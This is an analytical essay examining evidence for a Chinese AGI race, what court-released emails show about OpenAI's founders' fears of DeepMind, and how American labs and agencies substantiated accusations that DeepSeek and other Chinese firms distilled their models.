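The claim could be true even if labs and politicians found it useful. In a chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, describes the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The Wire China takes a similar view and says American companies are the ones racing. Rendall and colleagues write more cautiously that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public".

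People who doubt that China is racing to build AGI rely heavily on Chinese policy documents. Beijing modelled its AI+ Initiative on Internet+, a 2015 programme, and wants to spread AI through existing industries. Its most urgent goals are economic growth and coping with demographic change. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A country gains more from using technologies like these widely than from inventing them first. Matt Sheehan, who studies China at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Transformer that the Chinese Communist Party has thought about AI in this practical way for at least six years.

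Leading Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, argue that true AGI must have a body and interact with the physical world. If the government followed their advice, it would have less reason to concentrate its money on ever larger language models.

Those who say China is racing to build AGI can point to Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), whose heads have said that they want to build it. The government has also been building up China's chip industry, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has said that American companies should "worry a little bit" about Chinese subsidies. The government's language may be changing too. In its 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, it promised to "explore development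 paths for general artificial intelligence". Rendall and colleagues also cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that points against their own view, headlined "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence".

The line in the Five-Year Plan is weak evidence of a race to build AGI, because a promise to explore something doesn't commit anyone to a budget or a date. The translation is also uncertain. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, more directly means "general-purpose artificial intelligence". An official who uses it may mean AI that works in many industries, while an American reader takes "AGI" to mean a machine that can outthink people.

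The founders' statements are better evidence, though only about their own companies. A founder who announces a plan to build AGI may also be trying to attract researchers and investors, as American founders do. Transformer doubts that Chinese companies have enough money to match these ambitions, and notes that Zhipu has raised only about $2 billion, far less than Microsoft alone has put into OpenAI. The comparison is rough, since Alibaba can fund research from its other businesses.

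Low spending is hard to interpret because Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips and less capital than American ones. Under export controls, a company that badly wanted AGI might spend about as much as one that didn't. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on scale would make no sense for Chinese labs in their position, which leaves open what they would do with more chips.

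A chip shortage can explain why China spends less in total, but it would also give a government determined to reach AGI first a strong reason to pool its chips. Beijing has not pooled its computing power, which is probably the best public evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project.

It should count the same way for the United States, where companies also build their own data centres. A Chinese analyst looking at Washington would find a commission calling for a Manhattan Project, advisers who dismiss imminent AGI and a government that has allowed Nvidia to sell some of its advanced H200 chips to China. Rendall and colleagues take those sales as a sign that the American government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. In both countries, some companies say openly that they want AGI, while the government's aims are mixed. American companies have far more money and chips than Chinese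 ones, which is a good reason to say the race is mainly among them.

The sceptics are less independent of one another than they may look. Transformer's article is based on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, and Rendall and colleagues cite both that paper and his chapter. Many sceptics also want the United States and China to cooperate on safety, which would be easier if there were no race, so they too have a stake in the answer. But some of the history in Transformer's article goes against the publication's own interests, because its main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, also funded two of the think tanks that the article credits with shaping Biden's policy on China.

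### What evidence could settle it

Some kinds of evidence would separate the two views much better than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener puts the chance of a secret Chinese AGI programme at 30%. A government with such a programme might leave AGI out of its published economic plans 70% of the time, and a government without one might do so 95% of the time. Reading a plan that doesn't mention AGI would lower the estimate only to about 24%. Suppose also that a programme large enough to matter would leave visible signs of pooled chips and power 80% of the time, and that such signs would appear 5% of the time without one. A thorough search that found none would lower the estimate from 30% to about 8%. Outsiders would therefore learn more about Chinese aims by tracking who gets the best chips and what they use them for than by studying speeches and plans.

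Secrecy would be another sign of a state programme. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and he correctly guessed that they were working on a bomb. Rendall and colleagues say that AI is not yet as secret as nuclear weapons were, and Chinese companies still let anyone download some of their best models. If several of them stopped at about the same time, and their leading researchers stopped publishing, a state programme would become more likely. This would not prove that one existed, because a company may also stop giving its models away to make money. Most leading American labs already keep their best models' parameters private.

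Government spending could also help show which view is right, if outsiders could see what it paid for. Subsidies for chip factories fit both views, since a country needs chips to run AI in hospitals and factories as well as to train a frontier model. A large state budget for training general-purpose models, with a deadline and an official in charge, would be much harder to explain as industrial policy. So would an order to take scarce chips from companies that sell AI services and give them to a single national lab.

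Even good evidence of this kind would leave more doubt than a test of a released model, because observers have to infer intentions from actions, and the same action often serves several aims. Findings about China's aims also go out of date much faster than findings about its models. A model that has passed a test will still pass it a month later, but a new leader or a frightening breakthrough abroad could turn a policy of spreading AI through industry into a race within weeks.

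A claim about a rival's intentions can also help bring those intentions about. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the story of a race takes hold. Samm Sacks saw a small example at a conference in Shanghai in 2025, just as the White House released a plan whose first line declared a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. If Beijing started a crash programme to build AGI in 2027, that would not show that it had one in 2017, though many people would say the early warnings were right. American talk of a race might be part of the reason the programme began.

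## OpenAI's founders on Google DeepMind, and what court records later showed

The public has no record of what OpenAI's leaders knew about China when Altman described its supposed AGI project in 2017, but it has a detailed record of what they thought about Google DeepMind in those years, because Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, sued the company in 2024. Demis Hassabis ran DeepMind, which he had co-founded in 2010 and Google had bought in 2014. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* presents in date order the private emails that came out through the lawsuit and in two releases by OpenAI. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes further exhibits from the trial.

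The writers were addressing colleagues and friends, so they had less reason to perform than Altman did in front of officials. But they were often trying to persuade one another to spend more money or give up control, and fear of DeepMind helped with both.

### Founding a rival to Google, 2015

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Altman suggested a Manhattan Project for AI at Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran. He assumed that AGI was inevitable and that Google would be a worse owner of it than a new lab, but gave no evidence for either. His argument did not depend on Google being close to AGI. Google's lead in machine learning was not in dispute. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, agreed in pre-trial testimony that Google had been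 by far the dominant company in the field around 2015, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*.

Musk worried more about intentions. That November he proposed calling the new lab "Freemind", to contrast with what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that in court that year he traced OpenAI to a conversation in which Larry Page, Google's co-founder, called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI that might be sentient. He also later described a dinner with Hassabis as "extremely alarming", according to *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*. A conversation is evidence of what someone thinks, but the story about Page comes from Musk, who told it after the two had fallen out, and the emails don't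 record what Hassabis said at dinner.

Musk wanted OpenAI to announce a $1 billion funding commitment because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and he offered to cover whatever others didn't give. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, Musk donated under $45 million to the non-profit and everyone else donated over $90 million.

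### Hiring, 2015 to 2016

On the day OpenAI launched, 11 December 2015, Altman told Musk he had "just got word" that DeepMind would make everyone at the new lab huge counter-offers the next day. He asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Brockman later recorded that the founding team got an extra $100,000 each the day after the launch. Altman didn't name his source, but the claim was specific, and his recruits could tell him within days whether it was true. It was at least partly true, as Musk testified in 2025 that Page, Hassabis and Google's other co-founder, Sergey Brin, did everything they could to keep Ilya Sutskever, the researcher OpenAI most wanted.

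Hassabis wrote to Musk three weeks after the launch, objecting that giving AI away would not solve the safety problem and might be "actually very dangerous". Musk forwarded the message, and Sutskever answered that OpenAI would share less as it got closer to building AI, though openness was useful for recruiting in the meantime. Musk replied, "Yup." So the two founders privately agreed with part of Hassabis's objection. The message is weak evidence about whether Hassabis wanted to rule the world, since someone who wanted sole control of AI and someone who feared accidents might both oppose giving it away.

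In February 2016 Musk estimated that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" within two to three years was probably above 10%, though it might not be above 50%. The only reason he gave was DeepMind's resources. A month earlier, DeepMind had publicly announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten a professional at the board game Go, which surprised many experts. Musk inferred progress toward AGI from a Go program, and Sutskever disputed that inference the same morning. He wrote that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas, and that huge computer clusters mattered less than talented people.

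In the same email Musk wrote that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That rule may be sensible for a manager, but it makes his warnings weak evidence of rivals' progress, since he would often have given them even when no rival was close. Three days later Musk told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI should pay whatever it took to hire the best people.

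### Money and computers, 2016 to 2017

By December 2016 Musk was telling associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that OpenAI was not on course to catch up with DeepMind and that making OpenAI a non-profit might have been a mistake, but he gave no figures.

In July 2017, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI team, had about 100,000 GPUs, the chips used for training AI models, and that DeepMind allowed each researcher 50. He didn't say where the estimates came from. He had worked at Google until 2015, and his remark that Brain's experiments "apparently" used up DeepMind's quotas sounds like gossip from former colleagues. OpenAI had 600 GPUs and 55 staff, or about 11 each. Sutskever wanted 5,000 GPUs as soon as possible, enough for more than 60 for each of the 80 people OpenAI planned to employ by January.

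By his own numbers, OpenAI could overtake DeepMind's usual allowance for about $12 million in equipment and $5 million to $6 million in running costs. DeepMind could borrow more for a big project, as it had for AlphaGo, but the comparison still didn't justify spending billions. The case for billions came from Sutskever's separate estimate that AGI might take up to $10 billion of hardware, whoever built it. The timeline in OpenAI (2024) similarly attributes the need for billions to the company's own work on a program that played the video game Dota 2, which needed far more computing power than the company had expected.

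Eight days after giving those estimates, Sutskever reported that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated figures to run and jump. He said this was in DeepMind's papers, so anyone could check the claim.

### Control of the company, 2017 to 2018

That summer Musk and the others agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company, partly because of a newspaper report on China's AI plans, but they couldn't agree on who would control it. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and to be chief executive. In September Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him: "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we." They concluded that OpenAI should not adopt a structure that would let Musk become a dictator either. They offered no evidence about Hassabis, but their conclusion didn't depend on any, because a structure that nobody could abuse would be better whatever he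 was like. Musk broke off the talks, and OpenAI stayed a non-profit for the time being.

The argument came up again on 31 January 2018, when Andrej Karpathy, whom Musk had hired from OpenAI to work at Tesla, sent Musk a chart of papers submitted to a leading AI conference. Google had submitted 83, while Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT had submitted 20 to 30 each. Karpathy called this an imperfect measure. Musk forwarded the chart that afternoon and told OpenAI's leaders they were on "a path of certain failure relative to Google".

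The chart couldn't support that because it only counted papers. It ranked four universities right after Google, though nobody in these emails feared that MIT would build AGI. Brockman answered that OpenAI didn't encourage its staff to write papers, and that he preferred to count major demonstrations of working systems. He found two in five years: DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, and OpenAI's Dota program. This measure made OpenAI look good, and Brockman wanted OpenAI to grow on its own. Musk, who wanted to attach it to Tesla, had chosen a measure that didn't.

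Karpathy made a stronger case that night. He put DeepMind's 2016 operating costs at about $250 million, excluding computing, and noted that its parent company, Alphabet, had made about $20 billion in profit. He argued that progress in AI came mainly from computing power and data, so a lab funded by donations could not keep up. Each step was open to challenge, but an outsider could have followed the argument and checked much of it. The least supported part was his conclusion that Tesla, where he worked, was the only plausible source of enough money.

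Musk left OpenAI's board in February. Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, urged him to find a way to "slow Demis down", but Musk doubted that he could. Zilis also asked whether to stay friendly with OpenAI "to keep info flowing". Musk said yes and added that he would try to move three or four of its people to Tesla. In July Zilis passed on a rumour that some of Hassabis's inner circle met in a London coffee shop, without their phones, to talk away from him. She had heard it from Altman and another friend, neither of whom worked at DeepMind as far as the record shows. Both may have heard it from the same source.

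In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. Leaders who thought Hassabis might become a dictator would probably not have accepted DeepMind as such a project, however close it came to AGI.

On 26 December 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI's chance of being relevant next to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%" unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. He said it needed "billions per year immediately". As evidence he linked to a New York Times article about AlphaZero and added that DeepMind was doing much more. This was true, as earlier that month DeepMind's AlphaFold program had come first in a contest to predict the shapes of proteins.

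In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company with a cap on investors' returns. The draft announcement gave the rising cost of computing as the reason and didn't mention Google or DeepMind. Altman still cited DeepMind in private, telling Musk in October 2020 that OpenAI couldn't "hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars" and that Microsoft could provide the money. In the same message he said that OpenAI offered the public the most powerful language model in existence.

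### What happened to the forecasts

DeepMind had not built AGI by early 2019. This is very weak evidence against Musk's 10% estimate, because something with a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten. A forecaster who had said 1% would have given this outcome a 99% chance, only 1.1 times the 90% implied by Musk's estimate.

OpenAI's later success didn't refute Musk's "0%" either. His estimate assumed OpenAI wouldn't change, and it did, raising billions from Microsoft. Nobody can know how it would have done on donations. His certainty is easier to fault, because the evidence he had in 2018 didn't justify it. Google plainly had more money, chips and researchers, which would have supported a forecast that OpenAI would probably fall behind, but didn't rule out a small lab finding a rich partner or choosing a better line of research.

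Karpathy correctly predicted that OpenAI would need vast sums, but he was wrong that only Tesla could supply them. He had also warned that Google could quickly copy anything OpenAI published, but OpenAI itself built its GPT language models on the transformer, a design that Google researchers had published in 2017. DeepMind succeeded as its admirers and enemies had expected, and Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for AlphaFold. But the founders had judged the race largely by games, and OpenAI overtook DeepMind in language, with GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022.

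The founders may have misjudged DeepMind because they expected AI progress in general to come quickly, rather than because of any special bias against the company. They were at least as wrong about their own work. In the email that estimated Google's GPUs, Sutskever promised that OpenAI would "completely solve" adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool an AI system, by the end of August 2017, which was only weeks away. Researchers are still working on the problem.

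The fear of a dictatorship remains untested. The Verge's *Does Google even want to win at AI?* reports that Google reorganised DeepMind in 2026 and that Hassabis, who had been running it, became its chairman. This suggests Google has the final say over DeepMind, which makes a personal dictatorship by Hassabis a little less likely but does not ease Altman's original worry about Google.

### What a lawsuit can check

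The trial, which opened in April 2026, added to the public record. When OpenAI published Musk's "0%" email in 2024, it blacked out Hassabis's name and the link. The court exhibit restored both, so readers could see for the first time that Musk had offered a newspaper article about a chess program as his evidence. Brockman testified that Musk had been "fixated" on Hassabis, and recalled Musk asking at a dinner, "Is Demis Hassabis evil?"

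Questioning under oath is an especially good way to trace a claim to its source. *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* contains an example unrelated to DeepMind. In 2023 Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying, and OpenAI's board dismissed Altman soon afterwards. Under questioning, Sutskever said that several of the accusations came only from a colleague, Mira Murati, and that he hadn't checked them with the people concerned. He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is, and called second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation". No lawyer ever questioned Altman this way about his claim about a Chinese Manhattan Project.

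Musk and Altman wrote the first of these emails in 2015, but the public read them nine to eleven years later, long after OpenAI had hired the researchers, raised the money and changed its structure. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that on 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge said she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot". The jurors therefore never reached the merits, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes Altman's testimony that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money. Even if the jurors had reached the merits, they would have had to decide whether OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose, not how far ahead DeepMind had been.

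The parties also chose much of what the public saw. OpenAI released emails that made Musk look eager for a for-profit company. When Musk's lawyers quoted from Brockman's private journal, OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* accused him of cherry-picking. Even neutral readers can easily misread fragments. PC Gamer quotes an undated note, which it attributes to Altman, about "race dynamics vs Demis + brain", and guesses that "brain" means neural chips, though it almost certainly means Google Brain.

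Some of the most important conversations left no record. Musk told Zilis it would be best to talk by phone about slowing Hassabis down. Altman preferred not to email his thoughts on fundraising and hardware. In 2019 he offered Musk "some mild Demis updates", and they agreed to discuss them in a call. Executives who have watched this case will probably write down even less.

The largest gap in the court records is on DeepMind's side. Musk sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, so the case made their files public and left Google's mostly private. Readers can now follow almost week by week what OpenAI's founders believed about DeepMind, but still can't find out whether Google Brain had 100,000 GPUs in 2017.

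## DeepSeek, distillation and the evidence labs said they had

DeepSeek, which belongs to the hedge fund High-Flyer, alarmed American labs in January 2025. It had put two models online for anyone to download, along with papers on how it trained them. Outsiders could test how good the models were, but they could not check whether DeepSeek had partly copied them from American ones, as OpenAI soon suggested.

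### What DeepSeek published

The first model, V3, came out in December 2024. In its technical report, DeepSeek put the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. R1 followed on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek built it by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, so that it reasoned step by step before replying. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17% after its release.

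DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure covered one training run, but many people mistook it for the full cost of developing the model and wrongly compared it with the entire budgets of American companies. Bank of America called the figure "misleading" because it left out research, experiments and data, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. But DeepSeek had said in its report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

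Outsiders can check whether the number of chip hours is plausible. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters on each token (a word or piece of a word), and DeepSeek said it had trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3. Spread over 2.788 million hours, that is about 330 trillion operations a second for each chip, a third of the H800's rated maximum at the 16-bit precision that most labs then used. Well-run training often achieves that, so DeepSeek did not need hidden chips to train V3 as it described. The check relies on DeepSeek's word for the number of tokens, because outsiders can verify the size of the model but not how much text went into it, as Amodei points out in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

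Amodei had said in interviews that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, Nvidia's standard chip for American customers at the time. In the essay, he corrected this to a reported 50,000 chips of three related kinds, two of them weaker versions that Nvidia had been allowed to sell to China. The figure came from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and Amodei told ChinaTalk, "None of this is confirmed". He thought any H100s must have been smuggled, while Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek had complied fully with export controls. Owning 50,000 chips would not contradict DeepSeek's paper, which described training V3 on 2,048 chips, because AI companies use most of their chips for experiments and for serving customers.

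### Three replies in one week

On 27 January, in a post quoted in The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'*, Altman called R1 impressive for its price, promised that OpenAI would deliver much better models, and added, "we will pull up some releases". He was openly citing a rival as a reason to release models sooner, and because R1 was public, outsiders could check how good it was. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI changed its schedule. It released the reasoning model o3-mini four days later, but Altman had said on 17 January that o3-mini would be out in about two weeks. He did not name the releases he was bringing forward or say what OpenAI would cut short to do it.

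Two days after Altman's post, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen "some evidence" of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI says it has evidence China's DeepSeek used its model*. In Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025), a spokesperson said the company was still reviewing the signs. OpenAI declined to give details, according to AIN.UA's *OpenAI accuses China's DeepSeek of using its models for training* (2025). It used the allegation to justify banning suspicious accounts and to call for working closely with the American government to protect its models. Engadget's *OpenAI suddenly thinks intellectual property theft is not cool, actually* mocked the complaint, since OpenAI had itself trained on other people's writing without asking. The complaint may be hypocritical, but that has no bearing on whether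 DeepSeek copied OpenAI's models.

Other people soon made the claim sound firmer. Nolan (2025), in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*, reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said OpenAI had evidence that DeepSeek had used distillation to build a rival model. A year later, FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a think-tank brief, reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had both claimed R1 was partly trained on ChatGPT. In April 2026 Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute stated as fact, in written testimony to the House committee on China, that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack "in early 2025 to create its model R1". The date can hardly be right, because R1 came out on 20 January. Mahmood added that DeepSeek had described using "external data" to improve R1, but external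 data need not come from an American model. DeepSeek had also openly distilled R1 into smaller models, which is easy to confuse with the alleged distillation of OpenAI's models.

Amodei's essay appeared on the same day as OpenAI's statement but took no position on distillation. It accepted DeepSeek's account of its training and called many claims about DeepSeek's threat to American leadership "greatly overstated". He thought V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older and cost a good deal less. He was defending export controls on chips, which some people thought DeepSeek had shown to be useless. He wanted the government to enforce them well and extend them to the H20, a chip that Nvidia could still sell to China.

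As part of his case, Amodei estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance was falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was worse than the best American models by about a factor of two. V3 would therefore be merely on trend if it had cost an eighth as much to train as American models developed a year earlier. His example of such a model was Anthropic's own Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he said had cost "a few $10M's", declining to be more exact. Eight times DeepSeek's figure is about $45 million. DeepSeek was behind the trend, as Amodei suspected, if Sonnet cost less than that, and ahead if it cost more. "A few" tens of millions could mean either, and only Anthropic had the exact figure.

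Amodei's argument for controls depended less on that number. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that a company could smuggle tens of thousands of chips but hardly a million, so DeepSeek's success with 50,000 did not show that controls would fail once AI required millions. He also said that if the controls were not working, DeepSeek would probably have had only H100s. That was a fair test of the controls, but he applied it to an unconfirmed chip count.

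A few days later Amodei told ChinaTalk that Anthropic had regarded DeepSeek as probably China's strongest AI company "for over a year", which supported his message that people who had only just noticed it were overreacting. DeepSeek released its first models in November 2023, so if he meant this literally, Anthropic had picked out the leading Chinese lab within about three months of its first release. That is possible, since those models were public and good at programming. But he pointed to nothing Anthropic had written at the time, and it is easy to misremember having spotted a winner early. His answer about OpenAI's allegation deserves more credit, because he said he hadn't looked closely at the evidence and couldn't tell whether it was accurate, even though proof of Chinese copying would have helped his case for a tougher policy.

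### From server logs to an accusation

Anthropic explained in February 2026 how it had traced distillation to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. A lab that runs a model as a service can record who pays for each account, where requests come from, when they arrive, and the text of each request and response. Anthropic linked accounts that shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, then inferred their purpose from the content of the requests. A single request for careful data analysis looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it, sent from hundreds of accounts, look like an attempt to collect training data. Anthropic also traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers at the company.

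Each of these inferences could be wrong. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so users there often go through resellers. One reseller ran a network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixing distillation with other customers' requests. Anthropic counted about 24,000 accounts across all three campaigns. If that network was included, most of the accounts may have belonged to a reseller, and some of their traffic may have come from people with no interest in distillation. Repetitive requests can also have other purposes. Anthropic caught DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers, which it took to be part of training, but developers also grade answers when they test a finished model.

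Even a perfect log records only what the American lab's servers receive and send, so it can't show whether the rival trained on an answer, threw it away or already had something better. To measure how much copying helped, someone would have to train the rival's model twice, with and without the copied answers, and only the rival can do that properly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rival's model scores 70 on a programming test. Without the copied answers it might have scored 68 or 50, and the American lab's logs would look the same in both cases.

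The number of exchanges doesn't show how much a rival gained, either. DeepSeek reported that small models from Alibaba and Meta became much better at mathematics after it trained them on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. So a rival could gain much more from a few hundred thousand well-chosen answers than from ten million poor ones.

Outsiders can look for evidence of distillation by comparing the two models. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a distilled model picks up its teacher's mannerisms, and hoped someone would turn this into a statistical test. Anyone could run such a test on an open-weight model. But the web is full of text written by ChatGPT, so a model trained on web text can pick up ChatGPT's habits even if its developer never queried ChatGPT.

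### The accusations become more specific

DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of its paper on R1. The paper put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, using 512 H800 chips. In its replies to the reviewers, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but it accepted that V3's training text, taken from the web, included answers those models had generated.

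Reviewers can ask for explanations, but they do not search a company's servers, so the denial still rests on DeepSeek's word. The published method is better evidence. Other groups have since used similar methods to train models to reason, which shows that DeepSeek didn't need to copy, but it doesn't rule out copying. Copying o1's reasoning would also have been difficult, because OpenAI showed users only o1's answers and a summary of its reasoning.

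On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the House committee on China a memo that went well beyond its statement of the year before. The Taipei Times (2026) quotes OpenAI as accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs, and adds that OpenAI had begun raising the matter privately soon after R1 came out. OpenAI said that requests from accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had been sent through other companies' services to hide their origin, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models for distillation. The News reports that DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond.

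OpenAI was now accusing particular employees of using particular methods, so the committee could have asked for the matching logs, but the public still had to trust OpenAI. The memo came as DeepSeek was reportedly preparing a major new model, so if that model turned out well, officials could already attribute its success to copying.

Anthropic published its accusations 11 days later, with a count for each company. The September figure for Alibaba comes from a later Anthropic report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), as reported in ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). The same number appears in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*.

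| Company | Anthropic's report | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically sensitive content |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Programming, using software tools, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million | Programming and using software tools |
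| Alibaba | September 2026 | 151 million | Step-by-step reasoning |

DeepSeek, the most famous of the companies, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges in the February report. MiniMax accounted for most of them, and the evidence against it was the most telling. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An ordinary customer might also upgrade quickly, but a company trying to copy Claude's best abilities would have a strong reason to. Outsiders can check when the two companies released their models, but they can't see the traffic, and the sample prompt that Anthropic published only approximates the real ones.

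None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the February report. Companies often ignore accusations whether or not they are true, so their silence is weak evidence. In June 2026 Reuters saw a letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest known attack of this kind on Claude, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, puts the Chinese case. Alibaba had not replied to the newspaper by the time of publication. The article quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said the whole industry uses distillation.

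Tian is right that distillation is common. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, used it for its Olmo 3 model. CNAS calls distillation "adversarial" when someone gets access without permission and uses that access to develop models for a foreign adversary. Tian did not deny the specific conduct that Anthropic described. A lab's logs can be good evidence that someone broke its access rules, but not necessarily that the rule-breaker gained much.

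Anthropic's September report named seven Chinese labs and covered activity it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to ClawBeat's summary, some of the operators had silently passed their own customers' requests to Claude. If so, anyone who tested one of those products through the company's website may have been testing Claude without knowing it. Testers can avoid this by downloading the model and running it themselves. At the end of the month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

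### How much copying explains

Three US agencies went further than the labs in September 2026. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) names six companies and calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy. It also calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because the figure leaves out the true cost of data gained by distillation.

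Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had reached a different view five months earlier. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), she found strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models. But she said public information did not show how much distillation helped them, and she thought it unlikely to be the main reason they kept up. An AI developer needs algorithms, data and chips, and distillation mostly supplies data. Chinese companies also employ inventive researchers and can get secrets in other ways, from hacking to hiring people who know them.

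The agencies had seven more months of evidence than Anthropic's February report contained, and may also have had secret intelligence. But they justified calling distillation the core by citing "the sheer scale of these campaigns and their sophistication". Scale shows how much the companies wanted the data, but it doesn't show how much their models improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* also notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much of China's progress came from distillation.

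Some of the agencies' details are also wrong in ways that anyone can check. They say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. At least eight of the 12, including GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, came out after R1. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, so the agencies may have meant the later versions. But the list also includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September 2025, too late for a campaign that ended in mid-2025. It doesn't include o1, the model that R1 most resembled. The agencies also include gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot supposedly exploited, though OpenAI lets anyone download and build on it. These errors are a reason to be less confident in the parts of the advisory that outsiders can't check, though they don't clear DeepSeek or Moonshot.

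The disagreement matters for policy. The agencies advised American labs to monitor accounts more closely, share intelligence and subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers. Toner warned that many measures against distillation would also affect legitimate users, and a researcher whom a lab wrongly suspected might get worse answers without knowing it. This harm is easier to accept if distillation is the main source of Chinese progress than if it is one source among several.

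Anthropic drew a different policy conclusion in February. It argued that Chinese progress did not prove that export controls had failed, because much of it depended on American models. It added that distilling at scale requires advanced chips, so the controls limit copying too. This second point is only partly right, because Anthropic's own computers produce the answers a rival copies, and the rival needs its chips mainly to train on them. If copying lets a company do more with the chips it has, it weakens the controls, as Anthropic acknowledged. Better protection against copying might then be a more direct remedy than tighter limits on chips.

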